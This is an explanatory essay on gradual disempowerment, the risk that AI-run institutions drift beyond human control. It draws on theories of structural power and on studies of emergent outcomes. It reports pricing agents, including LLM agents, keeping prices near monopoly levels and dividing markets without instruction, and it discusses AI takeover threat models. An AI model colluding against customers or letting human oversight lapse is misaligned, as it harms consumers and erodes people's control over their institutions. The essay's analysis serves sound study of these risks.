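# How advanced AI could shift power from people to economic and institutional structures, and how to analyse power that no one holds

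## What it means for structures to gain power over people

People influence events largely through institutions, by voting, buying, working, investing, striking, and carrying out or refusing orders. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of the work inside these institutions and make many of their decisions. Some researchers argue that markets, firms and states could then keep running, perhaps very productively, while people had less and less say in what these institutions did. In their view, this could happen without any AI system rebelling or any would-be dictator seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the main statement of the idea, argues that people could permanently lose their influence through many small steps.

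### A board that stops asking

In one hypothetical case, a company's board has appointed an AI system as chief executive. The system obeys the directors. It meets them every week to explain what it has done and plans to do, and they correct it where it has misread what they want. The meetings are slow because the directors have to read, argue and vote. Then a rival company that also has an AI chief executive stops holding such meetings, and its AI starts closing deals in an afternoon that the first company would take ten days to approve.

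The directors see that they are losing contracts, so they tell their AI chief executive to bring them only the large decisions. It warns them that if they correct it less, its choices will fit their wishes less closely. They tell it to go ahead anyway. Some months later they raise the threshold again, and after that they meet it only to hear the results.

Directors across the industry are reasoning in the same way. Each board would prefer that every board kept its meetings, but expects to do better by dropping its own, whatever the others do. A joint agreement would solve the problem, but nobody has managed to negotiate one, and competition law makes rivals wary of arranging to slow down together. So every company makes many choices that its directors would have made differently, even though no AI system disobeyed or lied and each director voted for the instruction that led to this outcome.

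The case is imaginary. It resembles the stories in the AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), in which firms automate their management because those that hold back fall behind. Companies in 2026 still have human chief executives, though a few of the pressures in the case are already visible. A working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), cites an international survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which AI adoption by top executives rose by more than 50% during 2025. According to Axios' *The AI timing trap* (2026), the consultancy BCG surveyed 625 chief executives and board members, and 60% of the chief executives thought that their boards were rushing the move to AI. This is evidence that chief executives perceive pressure, but not that any board has lost control.

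Boards might also lose sight of how decisions are made even when no competitor is pressing the company to move faster. *AI in the Boardroom*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes a human chief executive weighing an acquisition. She once needed the directors' experience to think through the risks. Now that AI tools can produce summaries and scenarios in minutes, she has less reason to involve the directors early, and they see less of how she decides. This is a theoretical argument about incentives. It differs from the imaginary case, in which the board told the AI chief executive to stop asking, because here the executive stops on her own.

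### The terms

Nobody designed the industry-wide habit of leaving the AI executives alone, and no single director can end it by changing her mind. The habit is an *emergent structure*, a lasting pattern of interaction whose behaviour no single participant chose. Markets, bureaucracies and arms races are other examples. "Emergent" means only that the pattern results from many separate choices, not that it has wishes. A company can be a borderline case, because its founders design it and write down its purpose, yet after thirty years of hiring, mergers and habit its conduct may match nobody's plan. It makes sense to call the company an emergent structure to the extent that this has happened.

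*Disempowerment*, following Kulveit and colleagues, is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. The term applies to people collectively. One voter among eighty million has always had almost no influence on an election, but the worry is that all eighty million votes together could come to change little.

The loss can be relative or absolute. In *relative disempowerment*, people's share of influence falls while their living standards hold or rise. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the part that people direct only doubles. People then direct twice as much as before, but their share is a fifth of what it was. In *absolute disempowerment*, people lose the means to meet basic needs, even in an economy that is rich by conventional measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this could happen if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.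 They also note that rapid growth could hide relative disempowerment. The directors in the imaginary company, for example, may well be richer than ever.

AI researchers normally use *alignment* to mean the degree to which an AI system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to economies, states and cultures, and add that a system can be aligned in this sense without being just. Because people want different things, a claim about alignment is vague unless it specifies the system and the people. In the case above, each AI chief executive is fairly well aligned with its board, but the industry as a whole is poorly aligned with all the boards, who wish it would slow down. The industry may still be well aligned with its customers if they like its prices.

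*Single-single alignment* is the narrowest kind: one AI system does what its one user or operator wants. But what the user wants can be unclear. The directors asked for speed, but they also wanted to keep control of the company. If an executive follows their instruction and lets that control lapse, it has done what they told it to do, but it is debatable whether it has done what they wanted. Critch and another researcher, Paul Christiano, argued about almost exactly this. The same question underlies the central dispute over gradual disempowerment, which is whether people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system had single-single alignment. Kulveit and colleagues say that they could, because institutions can drift away from human interests while each AI system in them successfully pursues the goals that somebody gave it.

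### Who gains

Three better-known events can look much like structures gaining power over people. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask who ends up with the influence that people lose.

| Event | Who gains influence | Who loses it | Do the AI systems obey their operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems pursuing aims of their own | Everyone | No |
| Coup or power concentration | A small group of people | Everyone else | Yes, where the operators belong to the group |
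| Ordinary job loss | Employers, who need fewer staff | The workers affected, who keep their votes and may find other work | Yes |
| Disempowerment by a structure | Perhaps nobody, though some people may grow rich | People in general, in the end including those at the top | They may |

The entry "Perhaps nobody" is unusual, and some readers will suspect that it leaves out a beneficiary. In the imaginary case, we can at least check the candidates. The directors gave up their say. The AI executives made more of the decisions, but made them as instructed. The shareholders received larger dividends but had no more control over the company than the directors who represented them.

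In practice the rows overlap, and which one fits may depend on when one looks. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes early adopters who experience nothing but success. A financial firm's AI systems beat human traders, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. Anyone studying those years would correctly report that power was concentrating in a few firms and parties. Later in the same sketch, the people who gained at first are among those who lose out. When a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, the share price collapses because the systems had the better business strategy.

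Job loss overlaps with disempowerment in another way. Each round of redundancies can be ordinary, with decent severance pay and new work for most of those who leave. Over decades, though, these rounds could add up to disempowerment if institutions come to need hardly any human work and so have less reason to serve the people who once did it. An alignment specialist could also classify the silent board meetings as a slow takeover, arguing that an AI executive that lets its company drift from what the directors want was never aligned with them.

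These descriptions can all be true of the same facts. Critch illustrates this by explaining one imagined catastrophe in two ways. In the first explanation, many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part and none mainly responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce set off processes that gradually took control away from people. He compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body. The explanations are compatible, but they direct attention to different remedies. The first suggests building agents with strong preferences against pushing people aside, and the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure.

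His account also suggests a rough test, which is to ask whether the outcome would change if others held the participants' positions. Loyal AI systems in place of disloyal ones would have prevented a takeover, and different generals might have prevented a coup. But new directors in the imaginary company would face the same rivals and would probably give the same order. The test has limits. If AI-controlled weapons made coups easy, arresting one plotter would leave the opportunity open for the next, and the coup too would have a structural cause.

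### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than current AI systems. *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey of ways humanity might lose its future, includes the possibility that evolutionary development erodes what people value without any war or accident. In his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a mechanism. He asked who perpetuates the current system if everyone hates it, and answered "Moloch", his name for competition in which people who won't sacrifice some value for an advantage lose to those who will.

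Two years later Alexander applied the thought to companies in *Ascended Economy?*, a post he labelled speculative. It imagines economic activity drifting away from human control until the two are unrelated. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, the staff with robots, and finally the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each step is a good decision if the goal is profit, but the company also loses someone who wanted something other than profit from it, such as an inventor who believed in the batteries.

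Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) shifted attention to measurement. Machine learning makes numerical goals easier to pursue, and he described a slow failure in which society gets ever better at reaching such goals while losing control over the harder-to-measure things they were meant to represent.

In a March 2021 post, Critch introduced the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that continues much the same whichever agents carry out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He inferred that correcting or shutting down one AI system, or one company, might do little to stop a harmful process of this kind. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a taxonomy of society-scale risks from AI. It sorts the risks by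 who, if anyone, is accountable for them, and includes harms for which responsibility is spread across many creators.

Kulveit, Douglas and their four co-authors released their paper in January 2025, and a version appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier writers had mostly asked how competition could pull institutions away from human interests. The 2025 paper gives equal attention to why institutions have served those interests at all.

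### The argument in six claims

Put in plain words, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, broadly produce what people want. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which ties them to human interests without anyone's intending it. The second tie is easy to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it.
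3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both ties weaken, and what the systems produce might drift further from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people do, and so widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so that trouble in one can make the others worse. A company can turn money into political influence and then turn the influence into more money.
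6. If many systems drift far enough, especially together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they might be unable to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The last phrase has a technical meaning. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. The sixth claim could therefore come true even if everyone is alive and well fed.

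The first two claims describe the present. The third is the most important, since the fourth and fifth describe ways in which the drift it predicts could grow and spread. But the third claim is conditional, and the list gives no reason why institutions would come to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues argue separately that AI systems will become the more competitive choice in almost every role, and that decision-makers who resist the pressure to use them will be replaced by others who do not. The conclusion also depends on a premise outside the list, that people who noticed the drift could not reverse it. They defend this premise by arguing that the institutions people would use to push back, such as the state, would be coming to depend less on people at the same time.

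## Whether power needs someone who holds it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their institutions. Describing this as a shift of power from people to structures suggests that the structures gain whatever power people lose. Philosophers and social theorists have long disagreed about whether a market or a bureaucracy can have power, or whether only the people in it can.

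### Power to and power over

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes two meanings of "power". *Power to* is an ability, such as the ability of rich voters to affect an election more than poor voters can. *Power over* is a relation, which Alice has with Bob if she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. She can make his life go better or worse, change his options, or change what he believes and wants. For example, threatening to have his arm broken unless he hands over his employer's secrets would take away his option of keeping quiet unharmed, while showing him evidence that a leak would benefit the public could change his beliefs.

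A woman alone on an island who learns to fish gains the power to feed herself, but she has no power over anyone. Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment as a loss of "power to", so people could be disempowered without anyone gaining power over them.

The sociologist Steven Lukes sorted power over others into three dimensions in his 1974 book *Power: A Radical View*, and restated them in *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008), a written debate with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. Suppose that landlords want to prevent rent control. They could win the council's vote, keep the issue off the council's agenda, or shape the tenants' desires so that the tenants see high rents as a fact of nature and ask for nothing. Shaping desires is the hardest to demonstrate because there is no open conflict. A researcher has to argue that the tenants would otherwise have wanted something else, in line with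 their real interests, and Lukes's critics called that idea unscientific or paternalistic.

### Nobody to shoot

The debate takes its title from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to flatten his house. The driver replies that he has orders from the bank, and that the bank gets orders from the East. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver says there may be nobody to shoot.

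Hayward and Lukes argue over a less violent case. In older American cities, poor and black residents struggle to find decent homes they can afford. Some of the causes are easy to blame on someone, such as a landlord who turns black tenants away, but others are not. Factories left, middle-class white families moved to suburbs with lower taxes and better services, and the cities lost tax revenue just as more people needed cheap housing. Hardly anyone would blame a particular family for moving.

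Lukes holds that power is at work only where some person or organisation could have changed the outcome by acting differently. He counts failures to act and unintended effects, so an official who could have relaxed the zoning rules has power even if she never noticed the problem. But when an outcome results from the uncoordinated choices of many people, he calls the explanation structural. In his view, someone who cannot act differently only passes on what the structure determines, and is powerless.

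Lukes has a practical reason for applying the word "power" only to agents, because powerful people like to blame the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the Constitution state and local officials respond first. An assistant secretary admitted that the Pentagon could have moved troops in without the governor's consent, but asked whether anyone would have wanted that on their conscience. A sheriff in Michigan refused to wait for a formal request for help, although his governor had asked him to wait. The point at which officials no longer have a choice is therefore open to dispute, as Lukes accepts, and it depends partly on what they believe they may do.

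Hayward replies that laws and norms limit what people can do much as other people's actions do, whether or not anyone is at fault. A landlord who discriminates has power over black tenants even though he does not determine where they live and some of them find good homes anyway. In her view, he has this power because he narrows their options in ways that could be different, and zoning laws do the same.

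Hayward also describes a pattern that outlived the people who started it. From the beginning of its mortgage programme until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing, and less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. At that time, one could have named the officials responsible. By 2008, she writes, no government agency was discriminating in this way. But the policy had given white homeowners a stake in the property values of segregated suburbs, and their ordinary efforts to protect those values kept the pattern going.

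If nobody is to blame, it is unclear who should act. Hayward takes her answer from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who wrote about structural injustice, meaning serious disadvantage that arises even though most participants follow accepted rules. Young distinguishes liability, which requires someone at fault, from a political responsibility that everyone who contributes to an outcome shares, even if nobody can trace who contributed what. The family in the suburb need not feel guilty, but it has some obligation to help change the rules. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) also argues that power relations are more legitimate the more they let the people they affect help reshape them. One could apply that standard to an economy run largely by AI systems without first finding someone to blame.

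Lukes thinks we can object to a constraint without calling it "power". He adds that Hayward's own remedy relies on agents, because people must together gain the capacity to change the rules. This seems right, and it suggests that much of the disagreement is about what the word "power" should cover. The political scientist Keith Dowding (2008), in *Agency and structure*, argues that agent-based and structural descriptions of power need not contradict each other, and that the choice between them depends on what we are asking and whom we want to hold responsible. But Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, argues that each framework leaves some real cases unexplained.

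Like Lukes, Lazar reserves the word "power" for agents. He concedes that structures can affect people in ways we would call power if we could trace them to one person's decision. But we can describe those effects in other terms, such as the distribution of opportunities, while we have no other term for one agent's power over another. His usage also helps when analysing AI, because under it we must look for someone who could still change the system before we conclude that no one can. It doesn't weaken the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which requires only that people lose "power to".

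### Compulsion without a ruler

Other writers detach power from rulers more completely than Hayward does. According to Bahrami's (2025) summary, the French philosopher Michel Foucault described power as omnipresent because it comes from everywhere, and gave less weight to a ruling class. Groups at the bottom and the top of a social order may both accept their place as natural, which helps to explain why the order can last without constant force. But if power is everywhere, we learn little from being told that a particular structure has it. Hayward and Lukes also complain that Foucault's followers have not worked out grounds for criticising one power relation and not another.

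In *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, the Marxist theorist Søren Mau (2021) describes a more definite mechanism. He distinguishes economic power, which works on people's surroundings, from violence, which works on their bodies, and ideology, which works on their minds. A slave works because the master threatens him. A wage worker is free to leave any particular employer, but she has to work for one of them because she has no other way to make a living. Employers are under pressure too, since each has to match its rivals' costs and prices or go out of business.

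Mau calls this power impersonal for four reasons. It belongs to a social logic, the drive to turn money into more money, rather than to any person or group. Workers are not bound to one particular employer. Some of its effects, such as a movement in market prices, cannot be traced to anyone in particular. And it reaches people through their surroundings. In an economic crisis, he writes, no one is in control. But he does not infer that everyone suffers equally. On his account, competition could rule the whole economy only if most people had already lost any independent means of living, and the capitalists who survive a crisis can often buy failed rivals' equipment cheaply.

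Philosophers in the republican tradition, for whom a free person is one without a master, have usually said that domination requires an agent. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) starts with a single choice among options that are up to the chooser. Another person dominates that choice if he can interfere in it as he pleases, without the chooser having any control over his interference, even if he never interferes. A slave is still dominated, for example, when a kind master lets him do as he likes. On this view, a fall in prices that ruins a shopkeeper is a misfortune but not domination.

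A comparison of two fictional husbands challenges this position. Pettit uses Torvald, who dotes on his wife Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, to illustrate how men dominate women. Lukes compares him with Innstetten, an equally doting husband in Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest*. The philosopher Lea Ypi reads Innstetten as himself dominated by the social norm that requires him to punish his wife for infidelity. If she is right, he dominates his wife and is also dominated, though no individual is his master.

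Markets raise a similar difficulty for Pettit. According to *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019), if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference takes away people's freedom, then markets leave the vast majority of people in the position of slaves. That conclusion is so sweeping that one might reject the definition of freedom behind it. Pettit, the best-known republican theorist, says that his later work introduced or clarified a distinction between agential and structural domination.

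### A factory, a traffic jam and a ministry

Suppose a woman owns a chair factory. Cheap imports arrive, and her accountant tells her she must cut wages by a fifth or close within the year. Mau's theory in *The Despotism of Subsumption* (2023) fits this kind of case best. The workers hear the news from the owner and may well blame her, but Mau regards a boss's authority as only the form in which capital's impersonal power appears.

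Lukes would have reason to examine the owner's accounts, because she might be able to borrow, accept a smaller profit, or let the workers choose between lower pay and shorter hours. If so, she has power over who bears the loss, even though she cannot prevent it. Pettit's test depends on whether the workers can check her power, for example through a union contract. If one retailer buys nearly all the chairs and sets the price, the owner has something like a master after all, and what looked like market pressure is partly the retailer's power over her.

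A traffic jam is harder to describe as power. Two thousand drivers are stuck, each helping to hold up the others, though nobody wanted the jam. It severely limits what they can do for an hour, but it does not press them into any particular way of behaving, whereas the chair market pushes every owner towards lower costs and punishes those who resist. Hayward is most concerned with constraints that are unequal as well as changeable, and this one falls on everyone in the queue. She might take more interest in it if the drivers were people who could not afford to live near their work. Lukes would ask whether the city's transport officials could have added buses or charged a toll. If so, they had power over the jam, although the jam itself had no power over anyone.

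In the last case, a minister has the legal right to decide how often the state pays people who care for relatives. She wants weekly payments. Her officials tell her that the ministry's payment system can only pay monthly, and that a new one would take four years, longer than she will be in office. She signs a monthly scheme. The next year, her officials bring her only proposals that the system can carry out. By the third year, she has stopped thinking of others. The system's limit first blocked her proposal, then narrowed her agenda and finally changed what she wanted. These effects follow the order of Lukes's three dimensions of power, although perhaps nobody intended any of them.

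Whether somebody has power over the minister depends on facts that she may find hard to learn. If her officials dislike weekly payments and have exaggerated the delay, they have power over her. If the estimate is honest, and the engineers who chose a monthly cycle retired twenty years ago, the case resembles Hayward's suburbs, where a constraint remained after the people who created it had gone. Lazar treats software that only applies pre-programmed rules as a tool, which suggests that the power belongs to whoever put it in place. This view is less convincing when those people have gone and never meant to bind a future minister.

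He would judge an AI system differently if it learned for itself which schemes to classify as feasible and worked too fast for officials to supervise. By his rough test, something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect her, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. The old payment system clearly meets only the first condition.

### Whether power is a fixed sum

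Some contests for power are zero-sum. If one family buys 51% of a company's voting shares, the other shareholders lose control exactly as the family gains it. When people lose this kind of influence, it makes sense to look for who gained it. But other kinds of influence can be lost without anyone gaining them, because events can have outcomes that nobody and nothing decided.

People can lose power without anyone else gaining it. Suppose three councillors vote on whether to build a bridge, and each is as likely to vote for it as against it. A councillor's vote decides the matter when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Then the price of steel rises so far that the town could not pay for the bridge however they voted. Each councillor's chance of deciding falls from a half to zero, but nobody else has taken over the decision, because there is no longer a decision to take. The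 three chances added up to one and a half before the price rose and to zero afterwards, so their total is not fixed.

The steel market can be said to have decided against the bridge only in the sense that a flood might have, by making the bridge impossible. Similarly, in the traffic jam, two thousand people lose the power to reach work on time, and nobody gains it. When the road clears, they all get it back without anyone giving anything up.

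Describing power in shares can hide the possibility that no one holds some of it, because shares always add up to 100%. In relative disempowerment people's share falls, but another agent's share has to rise only if the total consists entirely of influence that agents have. Suppose that people once directed a whole economy and now direct a fifth of it. AI systems or a few rich owners might direct the other four fifths, or much of it might run in ways that nobody can change. Measuring people's share would not tell us which of these had happened.

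People can benefit without gaining power, like the shareholders in the imaginary company. The imports that put pressure on the chair factory give shoppers cheaper chairs, but no shopper chose the wage cut or could have stopped it alone.

### Evidence that a structure has gained power

To show that a structure has gained influence, a researcher therefore needs more than proof that people have lost it. The researcher would first have to show that the structure itself affects outcomes more than it used to, even where people's wishes and resources have stayed the same.

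She would also want to know whether its effects keep the same direction when people resist. She could check with the rough test drawn from Critch's work, which is to replace the participants. Suppose the chair factory passes to a new owner who hates cutting wages. If the new owner cuts them anyway or goes bankrupt, the market has a direction that does not depend on the owner's character, which is much less true of a traffic jam.

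Mau explains how such a hold could grow. He argues that the power of capital partly results from its own exercise. Competition drives firms to spread production across worldwide supply chains, which makes it hard for any single region to break away, because it relies on goods from many others. The general point does not depend on Marxism. If earlier compliance keeps making refusal harder, the structure constrains people more over time.

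Hayward and Mau might accept this as a gain in power. Lukes and Lazar would also require that the structure could have done otherwise. Oddly, their requirement means that the more relentlessly a market pushes wages down, whatever anyone does, the less it qualifies as a holder of power, because it has no alternative. An organisation that can weigh options and choose among them qualifies better, if it counts as an agent in its own right.

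AI systems may also have a better claim to hold power. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some of them as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They stress that this describes what the systems do and does not call them persons. They point out that AI systems already screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with little human involvement. These effects are large, but a bank that can overrule or replace its lending model still holds the power. If the bank could do neither, the power would have passed to the AI system rather than to the credit market around it.

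A researcher studying the ministry might find that three ministers from rival parties have signed nearly identical schemes, and that the officials and the supplier have both tried to change the payment system and failed. Replacing the system might also cost more every year, because each new scheme relies on it. She could then fairly say that the system constrains ministers more than it did a decade ago. To persuade Lukes that the system holds the power ministers have lost, she would have to show that it could have made the weekly payments and did not.

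## Outcomes that no participant chose: markets, algorithms and groups of AI agents

Even if a market cannot hold power, it can produce results that none of its participants intended. Researchers have studied these results in simulated markets, at German petrol stations and among groups of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. In some of these studies, they could replace a participant and see whether the outcome changed, which we could only imagine doing with the company directors.

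### Emergence without mystery

We call an outcome *emergent* here, in a modest sense, if it comes from participants responding to one another and we cannot infer it from any participant's aims. The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 paper "Dynamic Models of Segregation" gives the standard example. Silver and copper coins are scattered on a chessboard, with some squares left empty. Each coin stands for a household that is content as long as about a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Discontented coins move, one after another, to empty squares where they would be content.

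When a silver coin moves, the silver coins it leaves behind lose a neighbour of their own kind, so some that could have stayed now need to move too. The copper coins around its new position have a larger share of silver neighbours. The board usually settles into large blocks of silver and copper. In a widely used computer version, written in the NetLogo modelling language, households that want at least 30% of their neighbours to be similar end up with about 70% on average.

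Schelling's households would accept a mixed street, but they end up segregated because each move changes the neighbourhood for somebody else. Anyone with a board can follow every move, yet the result is more than the sum of what the households want. It would be only that sum if they all insisted on living among their own kind.

If we swapped one household for another with the same mild preference, the board would look much the same. No household could keep the city mixed by staying put, though a council that allocated the homes could. The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to separate people, but it doesn't show that they did so in any real city. In the American suburbs that Hayward describes, a federal mortgage programme had caused much of the separation.

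### Algorithms that keep prices high

Prices are a less obvious case of emergence, because firms are usually glad when prices are high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms that each left pricing to a program using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a score for every price it might charge, given the prices both firms charged in the previous period. After each period it updates the score of the price it has just used:

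new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score available next period)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profits. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain, Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN). Here π is the average profit per firm, πM is the profit under a monopoly, and πN is the profit at the competitive level, where neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under monopoly. The two programs averaged 0.85 across 1,000 sessions.

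To check whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program lost more from the cut than it gained. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could react to a cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level. The programs aimed to make a profit in both set-ups, so we could not have predicted the high prices from that aim alone. The high prices are therefore emergent, even though the firms would welcome them and only the customers would object.

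Calvano and colleagues also paired trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what each program had learned worked only with its old rival. The new pairs then raised their prices again in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, are more sceptical that high prices last outside the training environment. In their simulations, high prices also collapsed when programs met unfamiliar rivals, and returned only if the programs kept learning for far longer than a real firm would probably accept. This is fairly easy to reconcile with Calvano's result, because Calvano's programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle the first time, and even a tenth of that is a long wait for a shop. High prices did survive a change of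 rival when programs could see only their own past prices, which forced them to learn simpler strategies. Eschenbaum and colleagues infer that regulators should worry about competitors coordinating the design of their software, perhaps more than about what the software does afterwards.

Another doubt is whether the programs are engaged in "collusion", which for economists requires some scheme of reward and punishment. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes trained programs that reacted oddly to a forced price rise, by cutting prices below the earlier level. It suggests that such programs may have learned only to return to a familiar price after a disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had considered this possibility, but in their simulations a small forced price cut led both programs to cut further before prices recovered, which looks more like punishment than a simple return. The distinction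 may matter a great deal in law, but it doesn't change the price customers pay.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. Because stations that choose the software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers relied on decisions by the brands' headquarters, which conditions at one station are less likely to influence.

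In the 2020 working paper from this research, Assad and her co-authors reported that adoption raised margins (the gap between price and cost) by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not measurably change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did, so the effect seems to come from the interaction between the two programs. The data do not show what the programs were doing, and the researchers may have misidentified some adopters. Either owner could presumably have gone back to setting prices by hand, but would have had little reason to.

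### Asking a language model to set the price

Q-learning programs need long and expensive training, so some economists doubted that firms would use them. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and told the agents in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. The researchers did not tell either agent that its rival was a computer.

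The experiment tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each, with 300 periods per run. One version repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profit, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to monopoly levels. Neither version mentioned cooperating with the competitor, so a manager choosing between them might not guess that the choice would affect customers.

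Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause of the high prices in the notes that each agent wrote for its next turn. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and resumed the simulation. The agent then charged more. So a concern about price wars, at least as expressed in the agents' notes, helped to keep prices up.

According to the August 2026 version of the paper, the pattern also holds with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4, and when the firms use different kinds of pricing algorithm. High prices between language models therefore seem to depend less on which algorithm they compete against than high prices between Q-learning programs do. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, describes a related experiment in which language models with persistent memory divided up markets between them, each specialising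 in some of the products, without communicating directly.

It is less clear who could stop this. An owner who noticed the problem could change the instructions, but at a cost to the firm. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, and here there is none. They also see an opportunity for regulators, who could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they could not do with a human sales manager.

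### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the pricing studies, high prices persist because they are profitable. By contrast, hardly anyone could have wanted the "Flash Crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. Staff of the two main American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings on the crash that September.

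According to their report, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the contracts and began trading them with one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster, in a loop that no firm had intended.

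The trouble spread to individual shares as other traders' systems paused and buyers withdrew. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from the shares' value moments before, some at a cent or less.

Replacing one high-frequency firm with another would probably have made little difference, since several were trading in much the same way, but a different selling program might well have changed the outcome. When the same investor had earlier made a sale of similar size, using both manual and automated trading, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell instead of about 20 minutes. The official account also omitted Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Researchers disagree about how much he contributed, but at least one participant was deliberately pushing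 prices.

The futures market started to recover after an automatic rule at the exchange halted trading for five seconds. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. The crash is therefore an example of an outcome that nobody chose but that people could still stop.

### Conventions among copies of one model

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied something closer to a culture than to the pursuit of profit by traders and pricing programs. They took 24 copies of one language model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each copy had to choose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both copies gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. The copies remembered only their last five encounters, and nobody told them that they belonged to a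 group.

The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly. The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won far more often than others.

To check whether individual agents already preferred those letters, the researchers reduced the list to two, Q and M, and tested agents that had no memory yet. Copies of the Llama 3.1 model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. By an agent's third encounter the figure had risen to 56%, and later encounters reinforced the lead until groups usually settled on M.

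This collective bias came from how agents responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. After playing Q and then M, again without a match, it chose Q in only 45%. The claim that a bias arose without any individual bias therefore needs qualifying, because the agents had no bias at the start but already reacted unevenly to experience. Someone who tested a single agent with every possible memory could have found this, but hardly anyone tests a model that thoroughly, and the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable.

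Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the groups were organising themselves. Language models are trained on research about such games, so the agents might be repeating what the literature says about people. When given the rules, most of the 14 models tested identified a coordination game in which the best move was to repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the experiment's code biases later rounds towards the last letter that matched.

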